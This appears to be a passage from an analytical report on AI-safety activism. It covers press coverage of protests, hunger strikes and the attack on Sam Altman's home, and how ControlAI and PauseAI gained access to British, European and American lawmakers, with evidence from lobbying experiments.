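In *Framing Effects of Television News Coverage of Social Protest* (1999), Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber tested how coverage that favours the authorities affects viewers. Each participant watched one of three television reports about an anarchist protest, which differed in how strongly they favoured the authorities. People who saw the more one-sided reports were more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police, and less willing to support the protesters' right to express themselves. They also thought the protest had less public support. The experiment measured reactions straight after viewing and used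 a group that most viewers would already have found strange, so the effect could be smaller for more conventional protesters, such as engineers at a PauseAI demonstration.

### Legal protests

Transformer, which specialises in AI, published a long report on the London march of February 2026. Platformer, a more general technology newsletter, mentioned the march as background in *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, an article about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The article includes it in a wave of demonstrations, in a sentence that calls it "an anti-AI protest" and gives the organisers' figure of up to 500 people. The next sentence is about 200 people who marched in Virginia against data centres. A reader could easily assume that both crowds wanted the same thing.

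In April, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when someone attacked Sam Altman's home. When she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the attacker. Goldman mentioned the demonstration, but in an article about the attack.

A protest can also gain attention by coinciding with an event that reporters are already covering. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, demonstrators gathered at its headquarters and police made arrests. Among local reports, Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, led with the arrests, while Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, led with the protest and described the participants as AI researchers and community members. Katsuyama's version makes the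 protesters sound more respectable, but neither headline includes their demands.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices in September 2025 and delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet then began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's offices in London.

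Trazzi suspended his hunger strike after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. A San Francisco Standard (2025) reporter learned that he had stopped when meeting Reichstadter for a story. Sheremet planned to continue. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd reported that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge were among the outlets that covered the hunger strikes, and that neither company responded.

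Some of this coverage explained the protesters' reasons unusually well. Business Insider published a first-person piece based on a conversation with Trazzi, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), in which he explained why he thought the latest models were close to having dangerous capabilities. People who join a protest for an afternoon rarely get that much space to explain their views.

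Trazzi's demand varied slightly from one version to the next. In his own statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's managers and employees to do everything they could to stop the race to more powerful AI. Business Insider said he was urging Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to halt new model releases. His specific request was milder. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to stop too. The condition matters because a company can dismiss a demand that it stop alone much more easily than a request for a conditional promise. By February 2026 Hassabis had said he would accept a pause on roughly those terms, though nothing connects his decision to the strike.

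Many people who worry about AI risk thought the hunger strikes were a mistake. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* argued that they had no chance of forcing Anthropic to act and would probably attract attention only from people who already agreed. The commenter was right about Anthropic but too pessimistic about the attention, since Business Insider and The Verge have far wider audiences than the forums where AI safety people argue. But nobody has measured whether the coverage changed readers' minds. Critics also pointed out that a hunger strike shows how seriously someone takes a danger without showing that the danger is real.

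### The hunger strike of November 2026

Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He was mainly protesting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and each new version is better at making the next. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and several others sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving.

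Davis (2026) put the demand in the headline, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. Davis also gave readers a reason to take it seriously by reporting that Anthropic had told investors that month that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Callender published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) goes through them:

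- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products
- Anthropic ends all AI research and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty
- governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the country
- Callender decides that other work, such as improving human cognition, would be a better use of time
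- someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions
- civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours
- Callender's health falls below limits set in advance

This list gave reporters plenty to write about, but it made the demand harder to summarise. TechSpot's headline used the warning label, the most eye-catching item but the one that would do the least to stop AI development. The last four conditions are circumstances in which Callender would go home rather than demands. The coverage is a point in favour of PauseAI's habit of asking for one thing.

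Some coverage also got the technical argument wrong. Callender wanted Anthropic's warning to describe "instrumental convergence", which Davis explained as the idea that AI can reach its goals in unanticipated ways. The term actually means that gaining resources or avoiding being switched off may be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The other sympathetic explanation, in TechSpot, was accurate.

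By the tenth day, the tactics themselves had become a topic of coverage. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) noted a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how open they are to drastic measures. The gap raises a fair question about the movement, but that question is separate from whether Anthropic should automate its own research.

### Students occupy the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office

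On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs that said "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry.

The organisers were Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which campaigns against OpenAI's products. They told Futurism that the occupation was one of many actions that month, across more than 20 states, calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". One student organiser spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies buying elections. She did not mention extinction, so this was a protest about present-day harms and political influence.

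The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, fits the protest paradigm almost perfectly. In the article itself, Wilkins explains who organised the occupation and quotes their reasons at some length. In his account, the students occupied a lobby and the police "stormed" it. Someone who read only the headline would picture a more violent protest than someone who read the whole article.

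| Tactic | Example | What the coverage emphasised | How well it explained the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal march | London, February 2026 | Turnout, in Platformer | Poorly in passing mentions, well in Transformer |
| Protest with arrests | Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | Arrests, or the share listing | Not in the headlines |
| Hunger strike | Trazzi, September 2025 | The striker's fears | Well, but without the condition in the summary |
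| Hunger strike | Callender, November 2026 | The warning label and recursive self-improvement | In detail, with one technical error |
| Occupation | Gallup Building, August 2026 | Arrests and "storming" | Well, below the headline |

A few articles suggest that hunger strikes are good at getting reporters to ask why people are protesting, though such a small sample can't show how much coverage each tactic usually gets. A hunger strike lasts for days, so a reporter has time to visit, and the obvious question about someone who won't eat is what they want. An occupation ends with arrests, which reporters can cover without asking what the protesters want.

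### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day.

Nearly all other claims about his actions are still allegations. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, he travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman, threw the device, then went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, hit its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Authorities also say he was carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a document about "our impending extinction" that contained threats against Altman. According to the FBI's complaint, it listed the names and addresses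 of people who appeared to be board members, chief executives and investors at AI companies.

California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm.

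Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his lawyer, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said at a hearing on 8 July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but the defence was not seeking it then. He had not been convicted as of that hearing, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors have to show they have enough evidence for a trial.

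### What the campaigns knew about the suspect

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server and received one warning from its moderators. Goldman quotes a message from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It sounds ominous after the attack, but in a campaign group's chat four months earlier, it could just as well have been a call to write to Congress. PauseAI's public statement does not identify the message that earned the warning.

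Stop AI had briefer contact with him. He joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him yes. Duffy reports for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurance company.

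These accounts of the forums come from the groups themselves, which have an interest in looking careful. But PauseAI volunteered some awkward details, such as the moderator's abandoned attempt to delete the suspect's messages.

All three of the best-known organisations condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home, in quite different ways. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), a very short statement released the same day, calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and makes no argument about AI policy. Stop AI's post of 14 April repeated its commitment to non-violence and attributed the removal of its two founders to "provocative statements regarding violence" (quoted by Duffy).

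PauseAI wrote the longest response. After condemning the attack and wishing Altman and his family safety, it listed its contacts with the suspect, defended its purpose, and accused some commentators of using the incident to discredit peaceful advocacy. The list was useful to reporters, several of whom repeated the figure of 34 messages. The complaint about commentators was understandable but risky, because a group that defends itself in the same statement can look more concerned about its reputation than about the victim. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem with a shorter statement.

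### How reporters linked the suspect to the movement

The Associated Press report is mostly about the charges and gives the campaigns a few lines near the end, in which advocacy groups condemn the violence. A reader would learn that the suspect had no role in PauseAI, but not what PauseAI wants.

Goldman's headline described PauseAI and Stop AI as "anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack". Goldman opens by reporting that both groups condemned the violence and that the man involved was never a member of either. Goldman then explains why the two groups split over law-breaking, notes that PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and names the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. The article distinguishes between the groups more clearly than almost anything else written about them that month, but they got this attention only because of a man both had disowned.

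Duffy's story covers the widest range of incidents, grouping the attack with gunshots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, where someone left a note saying "no data centers", and with vandalism of robotaxis and delivery robots. She says that these acts come from a fringe and that mainstream groups distanced themselves from the attack. She accurately describes PauseAI's demand as a pause so that safety measures can catch up. The headline, however, refers to "the anti-AI movement", as if people who shoot at a councilman's home over a data centre and people who lobby for a treaty were part of the same group.

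Duffy interviewed Doug McAdam, the sociologist who studied Freedom Summer. McAdam said it was not unusual for a movement to produce a radical flank, and that this one was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. The coverage supports his claim about visibility. More people probably read about PauseAI that week than after any of its own protests, but the coverage presented it as a group that had to explain itself.

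### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the campaigns' message. She told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She worries about "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". She says she is not accusing Elmore of advocating violence, but points to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time is left. She considers the lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025, after the alarm about Sam Kirchner, one of the warning signs.

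The argument is partly persuasive. The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama was about extinction, and a person who believes that everyone he loves is about to die has a motive that someone who just dislikes chatbots lacks. But the argument doesn't explain why almost nobody who believes this hurts anyone, or account for the shooting in Indianapolis, which seems to have been about a data centre.

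Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating people who want to destroy technology violently with those who want regulation or a pause. He also thinks that ignoring the peaceful group is dangerous, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

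PauseAI goes further than Lubrano, claiming that peaceful movements keep frightened people from acting alone. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, made the same argument when she said that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Moreno-Gama's case doesn't settle this. If the charges are true, two years of access to a peaceful movement did not stop him. But he never went to an event or joined a campaign, so he never had the kind of contact that PauseAI thinks would help. Stop AI's firm answer about violence kept him off its forum, which protected the group but also ended any chance that someone there would talk him out of violence. If a court accepts that he was psychotic, the case will also be weaker evidence about the effects of rhetoric, although what a person reads can shape the content of a delusion.

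Weiss-Blatt's claim is partly testable. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe randomly assigned people to see the same political advertisements with or without mild violent metaphors. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. A similar experiment could compare a warning about extinction with one about job losses, then ask whether violence against AI executives is ever justified. Supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it, but if the extinction warning had no effect even on angry young men, Weiss-Blatt's argument would look much weaker.

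PauseAI's claim is harder to test, because people who turn up to a local meeting were probably less dangerous to begin with. A better study would follow people whom moderators had already flagged, and compare those invited into peaceful work with those who were only banned. Attacks would still be so rare that researchers would have to count threats instead.

Weiss-Blatt could be right that warnings about extinction frighten more people, and PauseAI could also be right that organised groups steer most of those people toward petitions. If so, it would help advocates to pair any frightening claim with something peaceful to do.

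OpenAI staff briefly seemed to disagree about criticism of AI. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said that some of it was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers" who shouldn't voice their concerns. Wolfe later said he thought better of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

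### What changed afterwards

The effects of the April attack are difficult to separate from a general rise in hostility. OpenAI was already encouraging employees to take off their badges before leaving the office. In July, Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) described violent threats against AI companies as rising and spilling over into real incidents.

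There is little evidence about campaigns' members. Sizemore said some people in Stop AI felt anxious about being too closely associated with the attack. Elmore described being "smeared" with a connection to it while trying to prepare for meetings in Congress. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI feared that more attacks would make a peaceful movement look dangerous. Attendance and membership figures from before and after April would be much better evidence than these remarks.

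The most contested development is how closely companies now watch their critics. On 9 September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in the American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called its methods a "pre-crime" approach. His evidence was of several kinds:

- In a 2025 podcast, an Anthropic security manager described a warning from Samdesk, a risk-detection company, that organisers had moved a protest forward. Anthropic used the hour's notice to take an executive into a hotel by a service entrance.
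- In the same podcast, a security manager said the goal was to move from reacting to "predictive and preventative" work.
- A job advertisement from August 2026, with a salary of $180,000 to $230,000, asked for someone to track and investigate threats. The list included terrorism, crime and nation-state targeting, and also "activism".
- Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking. Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its own policy.

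Avoiding a protest that organisers have publicly scheduled is ordinary security work, and most companies would report a man who said he had a rifle and a target. The advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism alongside terrorism without distinguishing a blockade from a legal march. Boguslaw does not report that Anthropic infiltrated any group or read activists' private messages to each other.

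The executive's trip and then the podcast both came before the attack on Altman's home, so the attack can't be why Anthropic began tracking protests. It may be one reason the company wanted another specialist in August.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch signs of escalation early. In *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, an article for a Turkish website, Ulaş (2026) reports that the company rejects the accusations. However, a secondhand report of a denial does not replace a detailed answer about what the company collects and whom it considers a threat.

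Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports a legal expert's concern that companies will feel more pressure to report people to the police as the public grows more hostile, even when they know some of those people shouldn't be targets. A campaign like PauseAI, which recruits people by promising that its protests are lawful and safe, risks losing cautious newcomers who stay home because a company might put their names in a file.

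## How do campaigners gain access to lawmakers?

Lawmakers can learn about a campaign from the news, but campaigners still have to ask them for meetings. The best-documented effort to do this is ControlAI's in Britain. The group started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and by May 2026 it had persuaded 125 politicians to sign a statement about superintelligence.

Campaigners or their friends supplied nearly all the figures for meetings and signatures. The official record of parliamentary debates confirms parts of their account, because it shows several politicians thanking ControlAI by name.

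### From a first email to a signature

ControlAI's staff began by cold-emailing as many politicians as they could. Two staff members usually went to each meeting. They explained why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, answered objections, and asked the politician to sign the statement.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Only 14 were with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the unelected House of Lords (peers) 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. These figures cover only people who agreed to meet, so they don't show how many ignored emailed requests.

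The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing looked risky when nobody else had done it. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings. After 40 or 50 signatures it grew faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and constituents wrote in. García Martínez acknowledges that deepfakes and rapid progress in AI also made politicians more interested, so the campaign was not the only cause of the faster growth.

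One politician interrupted a briefing halfway through to ask what they could do about the problem. ControlAI's staff now suggest a next step earlier in the conversation. Supporters have since asked ministers questions, written articles and called for debates.

According to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, meetings produced at most about 80 of the signatures. The rest came from politicians who signed by email or had decided before the meeting. Emails from constituents account for perhaps five to ten signatures.

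lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and the article discloses this. Journalists give similar totals. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported more than 125 supporters at the end of July.

### What the politicians signed

ControlAI's four-sentence British statement repeats a warning by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

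Parliamentary staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Some lawmakers did sign, and the statement's wording probably helped. A signatory only has to agree that eminent people have given the warning, and the demand is for something the Labour government had already promised in 2024.

The statement does not mention a ban or a pause, although ControlAI's wider programme includes a ban. In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the group's campaign, then listed a ban among its proposals. Some of those parliamentarians may not have agreed to a ban.

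The support came from all the main parties, and García Martínez found that a politician's party made surprisingly little difference to how a meeting went. A background in computing, or an earlier interest in a problem such as climate change, mattered more.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and judges it one of the fastest in recent British politics. It gained signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won over 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. But the comparison is less flattering if only MPs count. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, whereas ControlAI had fewer than 50 after sixteen months. The People's Pledge had a famous cause and Boris Johnson's early support, so ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar one.

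### What followed in Parliament

ControlAI's supporters soon began leading debates on AI in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he said he was grateful for ControlAI's support "in preparing this speech". Three weeks later Lord Hunt, from Labour, led a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. He and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group.

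The second debate shows that access to lawmakers does not guarantee their agreement. Hansard records ten speakers before the minister, and they divided about evenly over a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. The supporters included Labour and Liberal Democrat peers and the Bishop of Hereford. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the government's AI Security Institute and declined to speculate about new laws.

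In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, with input from ControlAI. The amendment would have let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, on Labour's left, and Sir Desmond Swayne, on the Conservative right.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* still listed the proposal as undecided on 3 June. The Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that MPs voted 255 to 77 that day against a different amendment, on reliance on foreign technology. The margin suggests that any amendment had little chance without the government's support.

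Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

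Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused to support a ban but was open to narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

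The next step was a debate in the main Commons chamber, which Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru was due to lead on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) calls it the chamber's first on the subject. ControlAI names Lake as a supporter on its website.

### Why a vote is better evidence than a meeting

A politician can take a meeting out of courtesy or curiosity. Signing a general statement is a little riskier, because a journalist or rival might bring it up later, but it doesn't commit the signatory to any particular law. Supporting an amendment means backing a fixed text that opponents can attack. A vote is an even stronger commitment, because MPs have to choose in public, often after party managers have told them how to vote.

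ControlAI's numbers shrink as the commitment grows.

| What British politicians did | How many | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Attended or sent staff to a first briefing | 140 briefings by February 2026 | Listening |
| Signed ControlAI's statement | 125 by May 2026, including 93 in Westminster | Binding regulation, with no details |
| Signed the letter to Burnham | More than 70 in September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence in Britain |
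| Co-sponsored Sobel's amendment | 11 MPs in March 2026 | Specific emergency powers |

The letter came from members of the two Houses at Westminster, so it is fairer to compare its roughly 70 signatories with the 93 earlier signatories there than with all 125. Most of those 93 may have been willing to support a ban, though some who signed the letter may not have been among them.

About a quarter of the people who signed the original statement sit in devolved legislatures and cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Peers can revise and delay a bill, but the Commons usually gets its way. The MPs who signed made up about 7% of the Commons.

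Signatories also have their own reasons for joining. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the call for the government to treat superintelligence as a security threat. She told Ahmed that success would also mean serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. A government could make that investment without treating superintelligence as a security threat.

### PauseAI's letter, conference and volunteers

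PauseAI's British chapter reached some of the same people through an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which more than 60 British politicians signed. The letter, published in August 2025, accused the company of breaking its safety commitments after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the AI Security Institute test the model. Politicians could sign without supporting a pause, as long as they thought a company should keep its commitments.

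A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK suggests that the letter contributed. The timing is consistent with this, but also with several other explanations, including embarrassing coverage in *Time* magazine and ordinary pressure from officials.

The letter was more clearly useful as an introduction. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke that December in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. García Martínez mentions MPs' speeches that month as a sign of ControlAI's progress. Both groups had probably spoken to some of the same MPs, so adding their claimed successes together would count some of them twice.

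PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 used a well-known guest to attract politicians. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, spoke alongside Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act. PauseAI counted speakers from four political families, the European equivalent of party groups, and eight members in attendance, only about 1% of the Parliament. But Benifei can influence how the EU applies the AI Act, and he argued that its code of practice could cover AI that companies use only internally. Some of the volunteers who attended have since met their own representatives.

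PauseAI says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about 6% of Germany's lower house. One volunteer in its German chapter is the main contact for politicians and works closely with ControlAI, which runs its own German campaign. Having one main contact makes it easier for politicians' offices to know whom to call, but the chapter would lose many relationships if that volunteer left.

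One volunteer in Australia described spending about six hours writing a first email and eventually meeting a politician's adviser. The adviser opened by saying that advanced AI was not the politician's area and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer, who had seen polls showing widespread concern about AI, found this hard to believe and went home demoralised.

The chapter now shares sample emails and the replies they received. An experienced member can join a newcomer's first meeting or go in their place. In Tasmania, an MP's office offered a meeting after one letter, and the volunteer who wrote it asked a more experienced colleague to attend. Another founder, a maths teacher with no political connections, also found direct contact worked better than expected. These stories show that amateurs can get meetings, but people whose emails didn't lead to meetings are less likely to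 write about it.

PauseAI and ControlAI also differ in how quickly they mention extinction. ControlAI mentions it in the first sentence of its statement. A supporter who joined PauseAI's London march complained that some of PauseAI's British campaigns to contact MPs left it out. The letter to Hassabis suggests that a group might do this to attract more support. The letter made a narrower point and drew dozens of signatures, but PauseAI had less reason to think the signatories shared its main fear.

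### Lobbying in Congress

Campaigners find it harder to meet politicians, rather than their staff, in the United States than in Britain. ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee on the work. Most of its American meetings were with staff, whereas nine in ten of its British briefings included a politician. A member of the House of Representatives has roughly seven times as many constituents as a British MP and a much larger staff to meet them.

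In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers over a similar period. Andrea writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings, at which two people from ControlAI testified.

PauseAI US relies more on volunteers. It planned meetings in Congress for April 2026, and a staff member later said its top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional offices in their home districts. This spreads the work over many more people, and offices find it harder to dismiss their own voters than visiting activists.

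Meetings with congressional staff can still be useful, because staff brief their bosses and often draft the details of bills. But staff can't publicly commit a politician to a position, so the number of offices visited is an even weaker measure of support than the number of politicians met.

### Do neutrality and non-violence open doors?

The British debates show that politicians from rival parties will work with ControlAI, but not that its neutrality is the reason. Supporters explain their involvement by talking about the danger and rarely mention the group's rules. Sobel, for example, wrote that he joined the coalition because superintelligence threatens national security. There is no similar one-party campaign to compare with ControlAI, so the effect of neutrality is a matter of judgement.

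Neutrality between parties at least limits how much access campaigners lose when power changes hands. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruits within one party, had more than 130 MPs at its peak but only 49 after the 2024 election, because the Conservatives lost most of their seats. A cross-party group would also have lost some supporters, but it could have recruited replacements from the other parties' winners.

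The evidence that a moderate image helps is slightly better. In the two January debates, Lord Hunt said he was "no Luddite", and Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Browning rejected the same label for people who worry about AI. Politicians this wary of looking anti-technology would probably avoid a group that attacks data centres, or even one that calls engineers murderers.

No politician is known to have cancelled or refused a meeting because of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. ControlAI's total rose from just over 100 in February to 125 in early May, less than four weeks after the attack, so support did not obviously collapse. However, a campaign would have little reason to publicise a cancelled meeting, and a politician who didn't want to meet could blame a full schedule.

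Confrontation can also get a group a meeting with lawmakers. In April 2019 police arrested more than 1,000 people during Extinction Rebellion's protests in London. At the end of the month Michael Gove, then environment secretary, met members of the group. But Extinction Rebellion had brought thousands of people onto the streets and was campaigning on an issue that ministers already took seriously. Stop AI has only a few activists and aims most of its protests at companies, so its record is weak evidence about whether the same approach would work for AI.

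PauseAI US still gets meetings with congressional offices despite Holly Elmore's harsh personal criticism of others. Her criticism may do more harm to the group's relations with other campaigners. One of her targets, who works on AI policy, says her attacks make it hard for people like him to work with the group. ControlAI's experience suggests that such relations matter, since many of its later supporters came through introductions from existing ones.

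### Experiments on contacting legislators

Campaigners' records can't show what a politician would have done without being contacted. Researchers can better estimate this by randomly choosing which politicians a group contacts.

*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) describes an experiment that Daniel Bergan ran with groups seeking a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire. The groups' supporters emailed randomly selected members of the state's House of Representatives but not others. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points, though the margin of error was wide. Bergan and Richard Cole found a smaller effect in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), where phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill against school bullying.

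These results are encouraging for PauseAI's letter-writers, because both studies measured votes. But New Hampshire is an unusual place to lobby. Its House has 400 members, who each represent only a few thousand people and earn $100 a year, so a handful of emails stands out. Legislators were also deciding on a modest bill already before them, whereas a lawmaker who gets an email asking for an international treaty on AI has no comparably simple way to act on it.

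The evidence is weaker for professional briefings, which are closer to ControlAI's method. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four experiments in which interest groups lobbied randomly chosen members of two state legislatures. The lobbying had no measured effect on the legislators' positions. It may work better on a subject that politicians have never thought about, and ControlAI says most had never thought about AI risk. ControlAI could test this by randomising the order in which it approaches the politicians still on its list.

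In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied whether donating helps people get meetings. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. These members had all donated to political campaigns, but the organisation chose at random whether to describe them as donors or just as constituents.

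| Most senior person the office made available | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Senior people rarely attended meetings in either group, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the experiment is close to what PauseAI US asks of its volunteers, and it suggests they should expect to meet junior staff. It also shows that offices make time for people who might help fund the next campaign, which PauseAI US can't do as a charity.

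### How much access does the industry have?

British ministers have to publish their meetings with outside organisations. lgonza's article uses these disclosures to count AI-related meetings from October 2024 to December 2025.

| AI-related meetings with British ministers | AI industry and its allies | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| All departments | At least 530 | About 1 |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 314 | 0 |

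The science department's ministers met the industry about five times a week. Google and its DeepMind division had 37 of those meetings, more than the 28 held with everyone outside the industry. The official register of consultant lobbyists lists twelve AI organisations as clients, some of which use two or three firms. ControlAI does not hire any lobbying firms.

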